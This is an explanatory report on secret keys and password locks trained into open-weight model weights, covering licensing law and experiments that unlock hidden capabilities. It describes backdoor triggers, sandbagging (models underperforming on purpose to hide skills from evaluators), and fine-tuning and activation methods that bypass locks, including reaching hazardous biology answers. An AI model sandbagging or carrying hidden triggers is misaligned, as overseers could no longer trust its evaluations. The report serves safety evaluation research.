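# Secret keys trained into open-weight AI models as a way to enforce licenses

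## What a lock inside published weights is meant to do

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the model uses to turn an input into an output, so anyone who has the file of weights has the working model. A developer who publishes that file loses practical control over who uses the model and for what. Several groups of researchers have proposed regaining some of that control by training the model so that certain capabilities work only for people who hold a secret key. In this report, a lock is any change to a model that is meant to make a capability work only with a secret key.

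Suppose a developer has built a good general assistant that also has advanced virology skills. The developer wants everyone to have the assistant, but only a few dozen vetted laboratories to have the virology skills. It also wants all users to run the model on their own machines, because a laboratory with patient records or unpublished results may not be allowed to send them to an outside server. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same problem and describes how developers now handle it with two separate deployments: the public gets a model with the sensitive skills removed or suppressed, and privileged users reach the full model through closed services. The laboratories can then use the virology skills but cannot host the model themselves.

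Developers keep models on their own servers for the control this gives them. They can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage and shut the system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). They can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hosting sites can hinder casual users by taking a file down, but motivated people can still find copies stored elsewhere. A license, the legal terms on which a developer lets others use its weights, can forbid misuse, but a developer can seldom enforce it against people it cannot identify.

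### Why a password prompt is not enough

A password check in the software around a model works only if users can't change that software. The program compares the password a user enters with a stored one and passes virology questions to the model only if the two match. Users have no access to the program when it runs on a server, but if they download it with the model, they can delete the comparison.

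This has happened with a simpler safeguard. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank image. As Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, recount, users could remove it by deleting a few lines of code, and one of them posted a tutorial that promised to do it in five seconds. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, treat every safeguard outside the model as trivial to disable for someone with the weights. Encrypting the file would not help the virology developer either, because the public has to decrypt it to run the general assistant. (The OML proposal, which comes up later, includes a formal version of this argument.)

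The check therefore has to sit in the weights themselves, in what the model has learned, where there is no single line to delete.

### Triggers as keys

A model can learn to check for a secret key through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a relatively small set of examples. At each step, the training program feeds the model some examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

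Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example of how this can plant a hidden condition. Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user's suggestion. A model trained this way still answers about 88 percent of ordinary questions correctly, but when the phrase comes first, it follows the wrong suggestion nearly every time. The phrase is a trigger, an input pattern that the model has learned to respond to differently. Security researchers call this arrangement a backdoor.

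A lock can use the same mechanism legitimately. The developer trains the model to answer virology questions well when the input contains a secret string, called a prompt key, and badly otherwise. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models of this kind in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* and noted that they resemble backdoors. The other option is a weight key, a secret instruction for rearranging or restoring parameters. Its holder applies it to the weights file and then types questions as usual.

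Training a key into a model's weights does not encrypt it, so someone who has the weights may be able to recover it. Khilar compared the weights of backdoored models with those of the original model and a few harmless fine-tunes, and looked for the word to which the changed weights had become unusually sensitive. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was part of the real trigger, and Khilar found it without running the suspect model. The method failed when the backdoor's maker trained against it, and Khilar tried it only on small models. It also needs the original checkpoint, which the maker of a lock may choose not to publish. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a prompt key is safe just because nobody could guess it.

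### Absent or only suppressed

A prompt key of a few words is too short to contain a skill such as virology, so if typing it makes the skill appear, the skill was already in the published file. The same is true of a weight key that only rearranges parameters. A weight key that restores missing parameters can contain part of the skill, but then the key is much larger to store and distribute.

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A reasonable prompt does not supply the capability itself, so it can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't contain a French-English dictionary. The capability is *hidden* from anyone who does not know the right prompt. A prompt-locked model possesses its virology capability, but that capability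 is hidden from the public.

Removal is a stricter condition than locking. Under the definition in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), a model has unlearned some data only if it is approximately equivalent to a model trained from the start without that data. Anything less is suppression or editing, even if it is useful.

A model that never learned a fact and one trained to withhold it can look the same from the outside. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small language models the birthplaces of invented people, then prepared versions whose contents were known in advance. In one version, 48 of the people had never been in the training data. In another, Kaleem trained the model to stop giving their birthplaces but froze its lower layers, so that the facts were certain to remain there. Answers to questions could not separate the two versions (scores of 0.51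 to 0.58, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation), but further training could. Kaleem fine-tuned each version on half of the 48 people and tested it on the other half. Since one invented person's birthplace reveals nothing about another's, a larger gain than a control group's suggests that something is still stored, and the suppressed versions gained more (0.65 to 0.80). Two standard unlearning methods produced models that passed one kind of internal inspection but still relearned the facts much faster than a model that had never seen them. The models had well under a billion parameters and each fact was one word, but the result bears directly on locks, because a public model that fails every virology question may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them.

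### The opponent

A lock must stop someone who has all the weights, some example data and unlimited tries, but no key. Tries are unlimited because the attacker runs the model on their own computer, where the developer can't read logs or suspend an account. The example data might be textbook passages or questions with expert answers. El Feghali and colleagues, for instance, tested their lock against an attacker who had half of the restricted material and wanted the rest.

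Zhang proposes to describe opponents by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. An opponent trying to break the virology lock may have one of the first two without the other. A programmer may know how to retrain a model but be unable to tell a good virology answer from a bad one, while a virologist can write the training examples but may need help with the training.

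Retraining itself has become cheap, largely because of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W frozen and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + γBA

Here B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two thin matrices together have about 131,000, less than one percent of that number. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that LoRA trains 37.7 million parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The main benefit is that training needs less hardware. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines notes that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA takes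 only slightly more than running it. The company also found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. So most people who can run the locked model also have the hardware to retrain it.

The opponent may also be more skilled or motivated than the typical user. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But one person who succeeds can publish the result, perhaps as a small adapter file, and others can then get the capability by downloading it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of shared text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

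### Bypass cost and relearning cost

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to a model's weights. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defense can at best make removal onerous. Even if a model resists thousands of training steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to get past the safeguard. The strength of a lock therefore depends on how much it costs to remove.

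Getting a locked capability without the key takes data, computing and skill. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the gold standard for suppressing a capability: restoring it should take about as much of these as training it into a comparable model that never had it.

For example, suppose that teaching advanced virology to an ordinary open-weight model would cost $100,000, mostly for expert-written examples. Suppose also that three developers each publish a model in which this skill is locked.

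| Bypass cost of the lock | Opponent's cheapest route | Opponent pays |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | Retrain the locked model | $300 |
| $80,000 | Retrain the locked model | $80,000 |
| $5 million | Train an ordinary model instead | $100,000 |

The opponent will pay either to break the lock or to relearn the skill, whichever is cheaper, so no lock can make an opponent pay more than the cost of relearning. With the $300 lock, publication has cut the price of the skill from $100,000 to $300, and the developer would have protected the public far better by leaving virology out. The $80,000 lock preserves most of the original obstacle. The $5 million lock is hardly better than that, because the opponent can relearn the skill for $100,000 instead. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), a proposal for protecting safety training, likewise acknowledges in its threat model that an attacker with much greater resources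 could train a separate harmful model, which makes protecting the released one less relevant.

Comparing total costs in dollars hides which resources an opponent needs, so each resource should be compared separately. For an opponent who has chips but no virologist, a bypass that takes a week of computing and no expert examples is easier than an alternative that costs about the same but requires those examples.

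The choice of "comparable model" also matters a great deal. Henderson and colleagues wanted a model so unhelpful for a harmful task that an adversary would rather start from scratch, and they measured its advantage for a given number of examples, n, as

advantage(n) = best performance from the published model − best performance from a randomly initialized model

with the same budget of attempts on both sides. An advantage of zero or less means the block works. That is a sensible test for their purpose, but today's opponent can start from another general open-weight model, which already reads scientific prose and follows instructions. Measured against random weights, a lock can look worse than it is, since even a model that had never learned any virology would show a large advantage.

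Marosi and Antal (2026) measured that head start in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained chess models without rewarding correct replies to check, then restored that reward. The most advanced models learned the skill with at most 0.8 percent of the data an untrained model needed, or up to 7.5 percent counting some preparatory training steps. The share shrank as the models became better at chess in general. The head start was specific to real chess. From the same starting points, learning an artificial rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the real one. The maximum effort a lock can impose on an opponent is therefore falling, because better general models need less data for relearning. It drops to nothing if someone else publishes an equally capable model without a lock.

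### Four questions for every proposal

An evaluation of a proposed lock should first establish whether the published weights still contain the locked capability. If the capability is only suppressed, the lock depends on nobody finding a way to reach it without the key. Asking the public model questions cannot show whether the capability is absent or suppressed.

The next measure is how much effort a bypass takes compared with relearning in a comparable model. It matters who does the measuring. Casper and colleagues report that developers of defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, while the best defenses attacked by other teams have withstood only several hundred training steps.

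A key holder, a person or organization that has received a key under a license, may share the key. A developer who runs a model on a server can close an account, but a copied key goes on working offline with every copy of the weights it fits. This makes revocation, the ending of a key holder's access, hard to achieve once the weights are published. An opponent who collects enough valid keys might also learn to make new ones. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model learned to recognize triggers only from labeled training examples, someone with the weights and an equal number of labeled triggers can reconstruct the rule. In Kaneko's setting that person is a defender studying an attacker's backdoor, while with a lock it would be the opponent.

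Finally, a lock may harm honest users. Casper and colleagues find that defenses which withstand repeated retraining tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency, so the public may get a weaker assistant. People also download open weights to adapt them, for example to a minority language or to medical notes, and a lock that resists hostile fine-tuning could obstruct that work too. The vetted laboratories have to keep the key secret, and their unlocked model may be worse at virology than one trained without a lock.

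## What a license can enforce without a lock

A lock may weaken a model for honest users, so before adding one, a developer should find out how much a license could do alone. Most open-weight models come with a license. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face in January 2026 and found an explicit license on 85 percent of them. Only 21 percent had an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses of the model.

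### Permissive and restrictive licenses

About 61 percent of these models had permissive licenses, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, which began as software licenses. They let anyone use, change and redistribute the material for any purpose, as long as the license text and copyright notices stay with it. A virology developer who chose one would have no legal ground to object to any use. Adding a separate use policy would hardly help. As Chae and colleagues explain, Apache 2.0 grants broad, unconditional rights and lists all the conditions for redistribution, which leaves no room for a prohibition in another document. Alibaba has still published a usage policy for its Qwen models, most of which are under Apache 2.0, but the models' description pages do not mention it.

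Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) put restrictions on use in the license itself. The one released with Stable Diffusion in August 2022 forbids using the model for medical advice, among other things. Meta included an acceptable use policy in the licenses of its Llama models. None of these is an open-source license. The Open Source Initiative's ten-point definition, listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor", so a license that allowed everything except virology would not qualify.

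By late 2026 many of the leading open-weight models have permissive terms. DeepSeek now approves downloadable weights separately from its hosted service and releases them mainly under MIT, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). *Open Source AI Wins* (2026), a post on the technology blog Intelligibberish, lists Apache 2.0 for Qwen and MIT for Zhipu's GLM-5.1, and quotes Google's explanation for moving its Gemma 4 models from more restrictive terms to Apache 2.0. NVIDIA announced in May 2026 that it would release future versions of Nemotron and three other model families under OpenMDW, a permissive license written for models that covers weights, code, data and documentation together (OpenMDW, 2026).

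Where restrictions remain, they are often commercial. Under the license of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months (Willison, 2026). The license of Mistral's Devstral 2 grants no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) warns that several developers release permissive and restricted models in the same family on the same date, so users have to check the terms of each file. These revenue clauses protect a developer's income, but they would give the virology developer no claim against a small group with harmful plans.

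### Why the terms may not bind

Use restrictions may also be much weaker in court than they look. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue this about US law, beginning with copyright.

Copying someone's work without permission is infringement, and a license gives that permission on certain conditions. A user who breaks the conditions loses the permission, and the owner can sue for infringement even if the user never signed anything. This works only if the owner has a copyright, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers have one in model weights.

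US copyright requires a human author. A developer chooses the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the model's billions of weights. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, and does not treat the person who typed it as the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think that, by the same reasoning, a developer might not count as the author of the weights. Copyright law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, however original, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

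A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, although people can't read that either. But a compiler produces object code from source code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. A developer could also call the weights a database of the training text. Henderson and Lemley are skeptical of this too, because developers seldom own that text and taking everything on the web is not a creative selection. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can run the same weights with different software.

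No court has settled whether weights are copyrightable. Chae and colleagues still found "no settled precedent" in 2026, though they also consider protection unlikely.

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. If a laboratory accepts the terms, downloads the virology model and uploads a copy without the terms attached, the developer may have a claim against the laboratory, but a stranger who downloads that copy hasn't agreed to anything. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing.

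Federal copyright law may also override the contract itself. It overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and contract law is state law. Preemption can apply even to material that has no copyright, because Congress deliberately left facts and ideas free to copy, and a contract with the whole public could take that freedom away.

Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the license that came in a software package, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties, unlike a copyright, which applies to everyone. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the songs, and the court held that its contract claim only duplicated a copyright claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*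 (2024), William Alsup, a federal judge in California, rejected claims against a company that had collected public posts from X. In his view, X was using its terms to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted.

These cases most directly threaten clauses that forbid building a competing model, because those clauses control copying and adaptation. Henderson and Lemley think narrow bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive. A ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy rather than control over copies. The virology developer's restriction might therefore survive preemption, but it might still be unenforceable against anyone who got the file from someone else.

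### What a license can still do

The best reply to this argument is that developers can make people agree to the license before they download. Meta and Stability AI already require people to click to accept on their official pages. US courts usually enforce online terms if users had reasonable notice of them, and Henderson and Lemley concede that the requirements are minimal. In a court that follows *ProCD*, a developer with a record of the click and a narrow safety clause could well win against the person who clicked, but the click doesn't bind anyone else.

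Trade secret law, unlike copyright, does not require a human author. However, the developer of an open-weight model has given the weights to everyone, and a trade secret claim over widely shared material depends on an enforceable promise of secrecy. Both state and federal law also allow people to discover a secret through reverse engineering.

Even doubtful terms may influence behavior. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main models. Klyman expects companies to comply because they risk being sued, and notes that most users have no interest in prohibited content anyway. Open developers can rarely monitor downloaded copies, yet their policies averaged 24.5 prohibitions, against 20 for closed developers. Klyman suggests one reason is that a ban has little downside for a developer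 that can't enforce it. As of April 2024, all 30 policies banned illegal content, but only 7 explicitly mentioned weapons.

Developers have shown little willingness to sue. In 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had gone to court over a responsible-use term, although people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the operators of websites that produced such images. Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of its Llama model in 2023, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices. A developer who sued would also need proof that a product runs on its weights, which a hidden fingerprint in the model might provide.

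Under California's AI Transparency Act, a developer who learns that a licensee has disabled a model's ability to label its output as AI-generated must revoke the license within 96 hours. The licensee is then legally required to stop using the model, but revoking the license does not disable the downloaded file.

To rely less on courts, Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models, with an acceptable use policy attached. They also want hosting sites to remove models that people repeatedly misuse. The new license would end the conflict between license and policy, but it could not create a copyright in the weights.

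Henderson and Lemley advise legislators to ban harmful uses directly, since a statute applies to everyone, however they got the file. They advise developers to emphasize technical measures over contract terms. Henderson had already co-written a paper on such measures, *Self-Destructing Models*. But the article also says that existing safeguards are weak, since removing 3 percent of a model's weights can be enough to disable its safety training.

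### Whether the law would protect a lock

Many countries have laws against breaking digital locks on films, books and software. If those laws covered locks in model weights, a developer could sue someone who retrained a model to get past its lock, even if that person had never accepted a license.

Congress passed section 1201 of the US copyright code in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 1201(a) forbids bypassing a measure that "effectively controls access to a work protected under this title", and making or supplying tools to do so. A measure controls access if, in ordinary operation, it requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A prompt key is information and applying a weight key is a process, so a lock fits this definition better than ordinary safety training, which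 has no key.

Section 1201 covers only locks on "a work protected under this title", so if weights have no copyright, it does not forbid anyone to break a lock on them. The developer might argue instead that the lock protects copyrighted text the model has memorized. Henderson and Lemley think companies are unlikely to make this argument, because the companies are defending themselves against authors who say the models contain copies of their books. In any case, an opponent who breaks the virology lock mostly wants facts and methods, which copyright does not protect.

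A second problem is that the public already has the file. Henderson and Lemley note that nobody has to get around an access control to reach weights that a developer shares openly. *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) supports the same point. Lexmark's printers rejected toner cartridges that failed an electronic check, and the company argued that the check controlled access to the program inside the printer. The appeals court disagreed because anyone who bought a printer could read the program directly from its memory. A model with a prompt key is just as readable. A developer has a stronger argument if a weight key supplies missing parameters, because the public file does not contain them.

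Section 1201(b) covers measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to make copies, but it forbids only the tools for bypassing those measures, not the act of bypassing them. It also applies poorly here, because a model that refuses to answer virology questions is as easy to copy as any other.

No court has ruled on a lock trained into weights. The closest official view comes from the US Copyright Office, which in 2024 considered whether researchers needed an exemption from section 1201 to test AI safeguards. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Office decided they did not, because bypassing a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention. Those safeguards had no keys, so a court could treat a keyed lock differently, but the court would first have to find that the lock protects a copyrighted work.

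European Union law raises the same question. Article 6 of the 2001 Copyright Directive requires member states to prohibit circumvention and the trade in tools for it, but only for measures that protect copyright, related rights or the EU's special right in databases. Henderson and Lemley cite a European scholar, Begoña Gonzalez Otero, who shares their doubts about copyright in models. The database right may not cover weights either, even though it rewards investment and does not require creativity. EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means little without the others. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2004 that money spent creating data, rather than collecting existing data, does not count toward the right. The court has not applied either rule to model weights.

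Computer-crime law is unlikely to help developers enforce a model's license. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter systems, or parts of systems, that are closed to them. Henderson and Lemley consider it a stretch to call fine-tuning hacking when the developer has released the whole model. Breaking into the developer's server to steal the key, however, would be ordinary hacking.

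A developer can still write its own ban on lock-breaking into the license. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid users "to enable functionality disabled by Meta". Such a clause has all the weaknesses of a contract. Henderson and Lemley also object that it makes no exception for good-faith research. Losing that research would be serious for locks, because outsiders need to test them.

The developer's legal position is much stronger against key holders. It can negotiate contracts with a few dozen vetted laboratories, forbidding each from sharing the key and setting a penalty. Judge Alsup expressly distinguished contracts between sophisticated parties from the mass terms he refused to enforce. Unlike the published weights, a key can also be a trade secret, so long as its holders keep it confidential. If the key leaked, the developer would still have to find out which laboratory had leaked it. And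 if an outsider worked out the key by studying the public weights, as Khilar did with the triggers of backdoored models, that could count as lawful reverse engineering.

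## Password-locked models: the first careful test of retraining

Copyright and contract give a developer little control over strangers, so a lock has to work without much legal help. Greenblatt and colleagues made the first careful measurement of how well a prompt key withstands retraining, though they had a different purpose. They introduced password-locked models in 2024 to test the methods that evaluators use to search AI models for dangerous skills.

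Evaluators worry about sandbagging, in which a model answers poorly on a task it can do well. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars, which hid their high emissions from inspectors. Major AI companies planned to fine-tune a model on a task before evaluating it, hoping that training would bring out any hidden skill. To find out when this works, the researchers built models that they knew had a hidden skill.

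In the experiments on password-locked models, the evaluator has the weights and some worked examples but no password. Someone trying to break a license lock is in the same position, so the lock fails if the evaluator can unlock the model.

### How the lock works

A password-locked model imitates a strong model when the password is in the prompt and a weak one when it is not. It learns this by fine-tuning on a set with two kinds of example:

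D = {(x, y) : x ~ P, y ~ weak(x)} ∪ {(k + x + k, y) : x ~ P, y ~ strong(x)}

Here x is a problem from a collection P, y is the answer the model should learn to give, and k is the password. The first half pairs each bare problem with an answer from the weak model. The second half puts the password before and after the same problem and pairs it with an answer from the strong model.

The training data contained two kinds of example. Suppose the problem asks for a program that reads a list of numbers and prints the largest. In the first kind, the target is an attempt by Pythia 1B, a small model that usually gets such programs wrong. In the second, the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" appears before and after the problem, and the target is a much better program from a fine-tuned copy of DeepSeek-Coder 7B. The researchers trained the original DeepSeek-Coder 7B on both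 kinds. The resulting model writes good programs for people who know the sentence and plausible but poor ones for everyone else.

A model trained only this way might treat any odd sentence as the password. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore added a wrong password to 80 percent of the weak examples. They took the wrong passwords from a list that included "Swordfish are the best fish."

### One example was often enough

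They built such locks for four realistic tasks. For each task, they used 40 percent of the problems to train the lock, 30 percent to try to open it and 20 percent to measure the result. They used the remaining 10 percent to train the weak model so that it would at least attempt the task. They repeated the main experiments with three random seeds.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Correct examples that recovered most of the hidden performance |
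|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Often 1 |
| Solving math problems | 12,500 | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia 1B | Often 1 |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Often 1, but short of the full level |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | A few hundred |

On the three tasks with long answers, training on 512 examples worked little better than training on 4. The examples for code and math came from GPT-4, so they did not match the style of the answers that the password unlocked. The examples also seem to explain the shortfall on code errors, because training on the strong model's own answers brought the locked model close to its performance with the password.

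Retraining on multiple-choice questions took more examples, perhaps because the answer is a single letter. A model can memorize that a particular question has the answer C without changing how it handles other questions. A whole program contains much more information and is harder to memorize.

A fine-tuning run took about one hour on one H100, a data-center chip that rents for a few dollars an hour. Greenblatt and colleagues trained on the same few examples many times and chose the number of passes by the test scores, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. They did not measure how much training a model would need to relearn the skill, but one sample program cannot teach a model to program, so relearning must take far more training than this bypass.

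A later experiment suggests that bringing out a behavior a model already has requires changing fewer of its parameters than teaching it a new one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that tuning 5 percent of the parameters of Gemma 3 27B was enough to bring out an existing behavior, expressing distress. Teaching it an unfamiliar habit, such as answering English questions in Greek, took at least 25 percent. These are habits rather than skills, and nobody had locked them, so the result is only rough evidence about password-locked models.

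Several controls support the main result. Worked examples in the prompt did not open the locks, so the training itself mattered. Training on the weak model's answers raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks, so merely disturbing the lock accounts for a small part of the effect. The locks opened just as easily when a difference in language and notation replaced the password, making the model strong in English and weak in Spanish or the reverse.

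Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether locks open easily only because developers add them late. They trained tiny models of 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions, and built the lock into some of them from the first training step. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that got the lock afterward, but the total was still small.

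"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" warns that a skill may be harder to bring out if the model has practiced it less. The locked models in the study had practiced the strong behavior on every problem in the lock's training set. The caveat is of little help to the virology developer, because training the model to perform well for key holders gives it the same practice.

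### Opening one subject can open others

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether an opponent without expert knowledge could still unlock expert subjects. They trained on 512 examples from one subject and measured performance on the others. In math, examples from algebra, geometry or number problems alone worked about as well as examples from all three. On multiple-choice questions, the transfer varied by subject. When they locked coding and math in the same model, training on one improved the other.

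Giving each subject its own password did not stop retraining on one subject from unlocking others. If the virology developer also locked advanced programming under a different password, a programmer might unlock both by retraining the model on a few correct programs. Separate passwords also weakened the locking, since the models performed better without the password and worse with it, especially where the subjects were hard to tell apart. So a developer cannot simply sell access to one subject at a time by giving customers different passwords.

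A narrower lock does better on this point. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built two locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times as large as those in the 2024 tests. One, Cedar, imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on almost everything unless the prompt began with a string of reserved symbols. The other, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security puzzles that required software tools. Its password was a tool description indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

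The researchers gave these models and three harmless ones to a separate group of evaluators, who did not know which was which. In 160 hours of work without retraining, the evaluators judged one of the five models correctly. They concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. A lock of this kind can therefore be a very good defense against people who can only type prompts.

Once the evaluators could retrain the models, training on a single correct example raised Cedar's performance above the level it reached with its password. One example also raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, although the researchers found this only after the evaluators had run out of time. The password raised Oak's score by just 13 points, so training must have done more than unlock abilities Oak was hiding. Taylor and colleagues also picked the training pass with the largest gain. Even so, neither a model's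 size nor how well it hid its abilities seems to have made the lock harder to bypass.

Training Cedar on one task usually unlocked the others, but training on a different task did not unlock selectively locked models like Oak. This is probably because an example weakens a lock only if the model would otherwise have answered it badly. Cedar was withholding its ability on nearly every task, so training on almost any correct answer weakened its lock. Oak already solved ordinary coding problems as well as it could, so training on them had nothing to correct.

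For the virology developer, this means locking only virology, so that an opponent would need at least one good virology answer. Keeping the lock that narrow would take work, because Greenblatt and colleagues found that their locks spread to subjects outside the lock's training set.

### Why so little training is needed

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, repeated the test on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their measure was the share of the hidden performance that a method brought back:

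recovery = (score after the attempt − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

Fine-tuning recovered between 90 and 103 percent on average for each model, where a figure above 100 means the model did better than with its password. The average for the largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, was 100 percent. The task was easy, since the questions came from school science tests and the lock only made the models choose wrong answers. But there is again no sign that larger models are harder to unlock.

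The same experiments help explain why. While a model works on a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Le and colleagues compared a locked model's activations with and without the password and found that they differed mainly along a few directions. They opened the lock without any training by setting the activations along those directions to their unlocked values. When they moved the value gradually in one small model, accuracy stayed low until the value was about 60 percent of the way from locked to unlocked, and then it jumped. Training therefore only has to shift the activations along those few directions to unlock the model.

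The switch also seems to be much the same for every subject a lock covers. When a lock covered two sets of questions, the researchers could locate the switch using one set and then recover 91 to 98 percent of the hidden performance on the other. In this way, they used school science questions to unlock answers about hazardous biology. A shared switch would explain why Cedar unlocked everywhere after one example.

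This second method would be less useful than fine-tuning to an opponent without the key, because it needs a few pairs of prompts with and without the password, or some other source of unlocked activations. A version that did not use the password recovered only about 28 percent.

### Circuit breaking

A developer could try to spread the lock through the network so that it doesn't depend on a single switch. Hofstätter and colleagues did this in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), which compares methods for bringing out hidden skills. They first trained an ordinary password lock and then applied a technique called circuit breaking. According to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), this further training pushes the activations in a band of middle layers away from their original values whenever the password is absent. Each layer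 in the band adds its own disturbance, so correcting only one layer achieves little.

According to Le and colleagues, Hofstätter's comparison found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden skills, but steering the activations could not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning to evaluators. The same finding is a problem for license locks, because the hardening stopped several less demanding methods but not fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can use.

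Two tests from 2026 had more mixed results. In one, Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent of its hidden performance. The model still had the skill, since its accuracy with the password stayed within four percentage points of the original, and removing the circuit-breaking component restored the plain password lock. They used fine-tuning as a comparison for their own method rather than as a determined attack, so an attacker could probably recover more than 19 percent.

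Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested locked Mistral models of Hofstätter's design in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. After full fine-tuning, the circuit-broken base model scored 58 percent on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25 percent, but the instruction-tuned version scored only 29 percent. LoRA did slightly worse on the base model and slightly better on the instruction-tuned one, where its results varied widely between runs. The base model scored 61 percent without any retraining when the researchers wrote the first words of its answer.

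Oddly, the models with plain password locks scored lower after fine-tuning than the hardened ones, at 28 versus 58 percent for the base model and 18 versus 29 percent for the other. This may be because the lock covered questions on hazardous knowledge, while Niyigaba and colleagues took their training examples from a general-knowledge test. When they instead trained only the components whose activity changes most when a model underperforms, both plain-locked models reached about 52 percent without the password. A lock that withstands one standard training recipe may therefore still fail against more targeted training.

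Tan and colleagues used another method to unlock circuit-broken versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They saved the internal values that each model computed while reading the password, then inserted them while the model processed a prompt without the password. This restored the full skill in all three. The method normally requires knowing the password, but they report that the password's exact content mattered surprisingly little. If so, these locks responded to more than the exact password, and a developer would have to check for that before relying on such a lock.

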